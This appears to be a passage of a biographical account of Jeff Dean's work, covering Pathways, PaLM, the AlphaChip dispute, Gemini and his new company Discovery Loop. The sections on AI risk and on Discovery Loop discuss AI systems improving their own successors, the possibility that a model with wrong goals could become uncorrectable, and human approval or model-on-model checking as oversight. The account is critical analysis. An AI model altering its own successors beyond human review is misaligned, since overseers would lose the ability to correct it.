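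Dean was therefore right that the draft's most striking number was far too high. But the correction appeared four months after he refused the paper, so Gebru and her colleagues could not have cited it. Asking for a fuller discussion of efficient models was reasonable, because some research was already public, including GShard, a large mixture-of-experts model from Google. The new figures also supported the draft's broader point that training could use a lot of energy and produce high emissions. They estimated that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A revision could have addressed all of these points.

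In August 2025 Cooper Elsworth, Dean and colleagues published *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*, which found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. The figure includes idle machines and cooling, which many earlier estimates left out. It excludes training and prompts for images or video, and a median is a poor guide to the total if a few prompts use far more than the rest. Total consumption can also rise while the energy used per prompt falls. At 0.24 watt-hours each, a billion prompts a day would use as much electricity in six days as training GPT-3 did.

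### Pathways

In October 2021, Dean also proposed a new model design in Google's *Introducing Pathways*. He criticised existing models because engineers usually trained a new one from scratch for each task, most handled only one kind of data, and most were dense, meaning they used all their parameters for every input.

Dean wanted one model that could learn thousands or millions of tasks and reuse what it had learned. Learning to estimate the height of land from aerial photographs, for example, could help it predict how floodwater would flow. The model would handle text, images and sound together, so that the word "leopard", a recording of someone saying it and a video of the animal would all activate the same concept. It would also extend the mixture-of-experts work by being sparse, using only the relevant parts of the network for each task. Dean wrote that two sparse models, GShard and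 Switch Transformer, used less than a tenth of the energy expected of dense models of similar size, with the same accuracy. He offered no experiment combining all three ideas.

Google also used the name Pathways for the software that would train such models. Paul Barham, Aakanksha Chowdhery, Dean and colleagues described it in *Pathways* (2022). Usually, every machine ran a copy of the same program and all the chips took the same steps together. This works for a dense network but is awkward when different inputs need different parts of the network.

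In Pathways, a single program describes the whole calculation as a graph, as in TensorFlow, and schedulers assign the pieces to groups of TPUs. Central control could leave the chips waiting for instructions, so Pathways prepares later steps before earlier ones finish. It can do this when the size of the earlier results is known in advance. In tests on up to 2,048 TPUs, Pathways was about as fast as the usual arrangement. The tests showed that the added flexibility reduced speed very little, but they used regular calculations and so did not show whether sparse models worked better.

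### PaLM

The first large test of the software was PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, which Chowdhery, Dean and colleagues described in *PaLM* (2022). They trained it on 780 billion tokens, or pieces of words, using 6,144 TPUs in two groups of 3,072.

Training used model parallelism within each group of chips and data parallelism between the two groups. It ran on almost 200 times as many chips as the 32 processors used in Dean's thesis.

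The researchers mostly tested PaLM by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters for each task. It beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English language tasks. When the examples showed their working and a calculator did the arithmetic, PaLM solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 55% for the previous best system. On 58 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests, its average score was higher than the average person's, although people did better on about a third of the tasks.

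| Dean's proposal | PaLM |
|---|---|
| One model for many tasks | Partly: it could answer questions, translate, write code and do arithmetic, but only with text |
| Text, images and sound together | No |
| Only some parts active for each input | No: it used all 540 billion parameters for every token |
| Software to coordinate thousands of chips | Yes |

PaLM was therefore good evidence for the software and for training one model to do many language tasks, but it did not test the part of the proposal meant to save energy. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a dense model is:

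6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

A sparse model that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need roughly a tenth as many operations as a dense model of the same size. Smaller dense models could also perform well. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, was trained on more text than PaLM but with less than a quarter of the computation. It scored 67.6% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with PaLM's 69.3%.

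### The dispute over chip design

Another project under Dean used neural networks to design the chips that would run them. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, including Dean, published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in Nature. Their method, later named AlphaChip, decides where to put a chip's larger components, called macros, which are mostly blocks of memory. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training makes those that lead to better scores more likely:

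1. The network places the macros on a grid, one at a time.
2. Another program arranges groups of the much smaller standard cells around them.
3. The system scores the finished layout.
4. Training adjusts the network to favour placements that led to higher scores.

The score, or reward, is:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Here λ and γ are the weights given to crowded wiring and crowded components. The system estimates the length of a connection as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around its components. If three connected components sit at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), the rectangle is 3 wide and 2 high, so the estimate is 5. Moving the last one to (1, 1) reduces it to 4, but the reward may still fall if the move crowds the components. The formula is only a stand-in for a chip's real speed and power consumption, which take much longer to calculate.

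Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the network on earlier chip blocks, then adapted it to each new block. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, who could take months. They also reported that Google had used the method for its next TPU.

Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher at Google, disagreed. He and several colleagues wrote a paper arguing that older methods did as well or better with less computing. One was simulated annealing, which moves components at random, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish the paper, saying it did not meet its standards, and fired Chatterjee in March 2022, saying it had cause. Goldie accused him of a long campaign of misinformation. Chatterjee sued, alleging that Google had punished him for reporting possible fraud. Dean had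 a conflict of interest, even if the refusal was justified, because he headed the division that refused the paper and had co-written the work it criticised.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, then tested the method, using the code Google had released and rebuilding the missing parts. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found that simulated annealing usually scored better on Google's own formula, and that a commercial program usually produced better finished layouts. In 2023, Kahng retracted his favourable 2021 commentary on the Nature paper.

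Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the Nature paper left out details needed to check its results and that its six-hour figure did not count pre-training. Nature had added a warning to the paper in 2023 while it investigated. In September 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum by the original researchers, who stressed the importance of pre-training and released a pre-trained network.

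Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answered the critics that November in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They said that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method as published, and that Markov had not disclosed his part in writing Chatterjee's paper. The technical disagreement is mainly about four things:

| Issue | Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean | Their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Cheng and colleagues skipped it, so the network could not learn from earlier chips | Google had released no pre-trained network at the time, and its public example did not use one |
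| Computing budget | The test used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many GPUs, and stopped training too early | Older methods gave better results with far less computing |
| Starting positions | These only help to group the standard cells, and leaving them out did no harm in Google's tests | They come from commercial software and shortened the wiring by about 7 to 10% in one test |
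| Test chips | The public designs used older manufacturing technology than modern TPUs | Outsiders cannot test the method on Google's confidential designs |

The objection about pre-training is strong, because learning from earlier chips was central to the Nature paper's claim. It weakens the 2023 replication as a test of the full method, but it does not show that the full method beats the alternatives. Google reported that AlphaChip shortened wiring on the Trillium TPU by 6.2% compared with human experts. Its use in several TPU generations is evidence that Google's engineers found it useful, but simulated annealing or a commercial program might have done as well.

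Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested the method again in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025), this time including pre-training and a stronger version of simulated annealing. They again found no general advantage for reinforcement learning. The new study answers the main objection to their earlier test on public designs, but only Google can repeat the comparisons behind the results on its own chips.

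## Chief scientist, Gemini co-lead and departure, April 2023 to December 2026

On 20 April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, explained the new posts in messages to staff, which Google published as Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind* and Hassabis's *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023):

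- Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind and took charge of developing its most capable AI systems.
- Dean became chief scientist to both Google DeepMind and Google Research, and reported to Pichai.
- James Manyika took over Google Research, which kept its work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI.
- Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind headed a new board overseeing the unit's research. Dean was one of five people who chose its members.

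Pichai called Dean's post "elevated", while two people told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune, that he would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions fit, because Dean gave up control of a research division, including the responsible AI group at the centre of the dispute over Timnit Gebru, but gained a say in the work of DeepMind's researchers and the lead on Google's most important AI projects. The first of these projects, a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, became Gemini.

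### Gemini

Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. Dean shared its technical leadership with Oriol Vinyals, his co-author on the distillation paper. Noam Shazeer, who had worked with Dean on the mixture of experts, returned to Google in 2024 and became the third co-lead. He left for OpenAI in June 2026. The co-leads coordinated much of the work through chat rooms. In May 2025 Dean told an audience at the investment firm Sequoia Capital (*LIVE*) that he was in about 200 of them and woke each morning to messages from colleagues in London.

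Gemini adopted two parts of Dean's Pathways proposal that PaLM had left out. It handled images, sound and video as well as text, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture of experts. Dean still found the design too regular, because every expert was the same size and the paths through the network soon merged again. He wanted some paths to use 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as others. He also wanted separate teams to train modules for areas such as Southeast Asian languages or the programming language Haskell, and attach them to a larger model. Engineers would then no longer have to choose between training a model on more multilingual text or more code.

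In a joint interview with Dean published in February 2025, Shazeer told Patel that he saw a drawback, because researchers learn most from comparing complete training runs, which is easier if each run starts from scratch. Dean suggested freezing a version of the model and changing one module at a time. But he admitted at Sequoia that the existing method worked so well that it was hard to replace.

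Google trained Gemini 1.5 in data centres in several metropolitan areas at once. Unlike in DistBelief, the copies of the network waited for one another after each step. A training step for a large model takes a few seconds, while a signal might take 50 milliseconds to travel between sites. One such delay adds only 2.5% to a two-second step. It is harder to provide enough network capacity to exchange all the gradients within a step. For the largest models, Pathways coordinated tens of thousands of chips.

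Shazeer preferred this arrangement because he could repeat an experiment and get the same result. Dean still liked letting copies run without waiting because it made training easier to expand, and he suggested recording the order of the updates so that engineers could replay a run. Dean thought better algorithms had contributed at least as much as extra hardware to the improvement from one Gemini generation to the next. Algorithmic improvements were difficult to combine, and Shazeer estimated that they failed to work well together about half the time.

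Google took the lead with Gemini 3, which Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) announced on 18 November 2025 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that it outperformed every rival model and prompted OpenAI to declare an internal "code red". Google did not keep its lead. In May 2026 it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it missed that deadline and another in mid-July. Nolan counts three missed deadlines in all, and Google still had not released the model when Dean left in August.

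By then Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index by the company Artificial Analysis. Three Google DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had not given enough priority to coding. Google was losing ground in model quality, but the Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in November 2025 to more than 950 million by August, a figure Pichai gave in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which he wrote with Hassabis. Dean was one of several people in charge, and none of these accounts describes his part in setting priorities, so it is hard to credit him with the lead or blame him for the delays.

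Google released Gemini 4 after he had left, although it had begun training the model by August. It first gave a version called Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). It opened Argon to the public on 13 October, the date of Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Carbon as Google's strongest model, and Carbon became generally available on 10 November. A cheaper version, Neon, followed on 18 November.

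### Views on AI progress and risk

Dean told Patel that AI could speed up AI research itself. Researchers already tested many ideas on small models, tried the promising ones on larger models and combined the best in the next Gemini. Dean hoped they could do this 100 times faster by "gently steering" an automated search. Shazeer guessed that even a brilliant researcher's idea had about a 2% chance of working. If each idea succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of 100 works is:

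1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Shazeer pointed out that automation would not speed up the largest experiments, which researchers can run only a few at a time. Designing a chip took 12 to 18 months and about 150 people. Dean hoped a few people with automated tools could design one much faster, but manufacturing an advanced chip would still take three to five months.

Patel asked whether better models could produce still better ones at an accelerating rate, until they far exceeded human intelligence. Shazeer replied "quite possibly", and Dean agreed. Models of the day could solve problems of about ten steps 80% of the time, and Dean expected models two or three generations later to solve problems of 100 to 1,000 steps 90% of the time.

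This would need a much larger improvement than the percentages suggest. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, the success rate for one step is the overall rate raised to the power of one over the number of steps:

| Problem | Overall success | Failure rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 80% | 2.2% |
| 100 steps | 90% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 steps | 90% | 0.011% |

A model would therefore have to make about 20 to 200 times fewer errors per step, or learn to detect and correct its errors as it works.

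On risk, Dean placed himself between people who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and people who see nothing to worry about. He mentioned misinformation and automated hacking as dangers. He described safety as an engineering problem and cited aircraft software as a risky technology that engineers had made reliable. Patel objected that an aircraft does not redesign itself. He said that if an AI system with the wrong goals helped build its successors, people might not be able to correct the mistake later.

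Shazeer answered that models could check other models, because recognising a dangerous output is easier than producing one. Patel replied that AI would eventually write much of the checking software too. Dean proposed keeping "a human in charge" of automated research. The system would explore ideas, but people would decide which changes went into the main code. He added that a company offering a model through its own service can watch how people use it and set limits.

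Human approval would help if reviewers understood the changes and had time to examine them. A search 100 times faster would make the changes harder to understand and leave less time to review them. Patel also asked what Dean would want to know about a model before letting it write AI research code. Dean said in general terms that he would want to understand its capabilities and likely behaviour, but he named no test it would have to pass.

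At Sequoia in May 2025, someone asked Dean when an AI would be able to work around the clock at the level of a junior engineer. He said this was "probably possible in the next year-ish". Besides writing code, he said, the AI would have to run tests, find performance problems and use engineers' tools, and it could learn much of this from documentation and practice.

Dean's forecast was about right for many programming tasks. By mid-2026, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could write code, run it, test it and correct mistakes with little help. But Dean had not defined a test for "junior engineer", and the forecast is harder to judge for work that depends on knowing a company and its staff. Google was slow to act on what he had predicted. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan dated its neglect of coding to the summer of 2025, just after Dean made the forecast.

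### Military AI

In 2018 Dean signed a public pledge not to take part in or "support the development, manufacture, trade, or use of lethal autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack people without human control. Hassabis and DeepMind also signed it. Google published its AI Principles the same year, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. The principles prohibited weapons intended mainly to injure people and surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions, announcing the change in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Dean's pledge was personal and did not depend on the company's rules, so it still applied.

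In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Dean publicly opposed both uses in February. After talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed, the government labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

On 9 March Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI asked to file an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that they argued punishing Anthropic would damage the American AI industry. They signed in a personal capacity.

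The following month Google signed its own deal, which let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees opposed it in an open letter to Pichai. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. Google's deal also weakened a safeguard Dean had described to Patel, because Google probably cannot watch how people use a model on a classified network.

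Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, left in June over the deal. His *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* accused Dean of failing to use his influence. By his account, Turner had written a 25-page proposal for limits on military use and met Dean for lunch, hoping Dean would threaten to resign. Turner believed such a threat could have stopped the deal, but guessed that Dean never made one, reasoning that the contract would otherwise have contained at least some binding limits.

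That inference is weak. Pichai could have signed the same contract even if Dean had threatened to resign, and Dean could have objected privately without making that threat. Turner himself gave Dean credit for the amicus brief, which broke with Google's silence.

Turner also argued that, whatever Dean had told Pichai, people who had signed the pledge should explain how staying at Google was consistent with it, say they no longer held to it, or leave. The disagreement is over what "support" means. Supplying Gemini, a general-purpose model, to the Pentagon is not the same as building a weapon, but the contract gave Google no binding way to prevent its use in one. Dean is not known to have replied publicly to Turner.

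### Departure

Dean left on 5 August 2026. He told The New York Times that an independent company could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to the Axios article *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. No public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon deal.

The same day, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over the unit, reporting to Pichai. A Google spokesperson said Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of role were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. The shared date alone does not contradict this. Google had already agreed to invest in Dean's company, Discovery Loop, and to provide its cloud computing, which suggests Google knew about the departure in advance.

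Either way, Gemini lost its remaining technical co-leads, Dean and Vinyals, on the day Google named the executive who would build Gemini 4. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* noted that Pichai's farewell mentioned Dean and Ghemawat but not Vinyals or Quoc Le.

### Discovery Loop

Dean became chief executive of Discovery Loop, which is trying to automate the repeated experiments of science and engineering. Discovery Loop describes a cycle in which AI agents propose an experiment, run it, study the results and use them to choose the next one. In machine learning, for example, an agent looking for a better step size could:

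1. propose ten values
2. train a small network with each
3. compare the errors
4. propose ten more values close to the best one

The company plans to run thousands of such experiments at once. It is starting with machine learning and using the results to improve its own systems. Later goals include better medicines, cheaper solar power and clean water.

The method needs an outcome that a computer can measure, and works best when the measurement is quick. A small network may take an hour to train, but a medical trial can take years, and AI cannot shorten the time patients need to respond. A quick substitute measure, such as AlphaChip's score, can mislead.

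Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that it had raised $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Alphabet also invested, as did more than 200 individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton and the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

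Neither the company's valuation nor the size of Alphabet's stake is public. In August, Business Insider reported talks at a valuation of about $10 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. At that valuation, the round's investors would together own about 12% of the company if the figure included the new money, or about 11% if it did not.

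The company had 43 staff by December. In its first days they had built their own file system, version control and software for scheduling jobs on a cluster, much as Dean and Ghemawat had done at Google. Dean also gave three measures of its progress, all without a published benchmark:

| Company's figure | What is missing |
|---|---|
| More than 5,000 automated improvement loops | How many produced an improvement, and how large |
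| At least ten times the productivity per person seen elsewhere | The measures used and the organisations compared |
| Experiments on the scale of much larger organisations | The number of experiments or the computing power used |

The first figure shows that the system is running, but not how well it works. No one can check the productivity figure without knowing what Dean measured. He wrote that the company had begun sharing early results with a few other companies.

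Discovery Loop said on its launch website that it hoped its AI would be a positive force for humanity. Neither the website nor Dean's December post included a safety policy, tests for dangerous capabilities or rules for human approval, though the company may have such safeguards without having published them. They matter here because the company's agents work on improving its own models, the kind of feedback loop Patel had asked about. Dean answered in 2025 that people should decide which changes to adopt. In December he wrote that the company's infrastructure let it "automatically improve" its systems, but he did not mention whether a person approves the changes.
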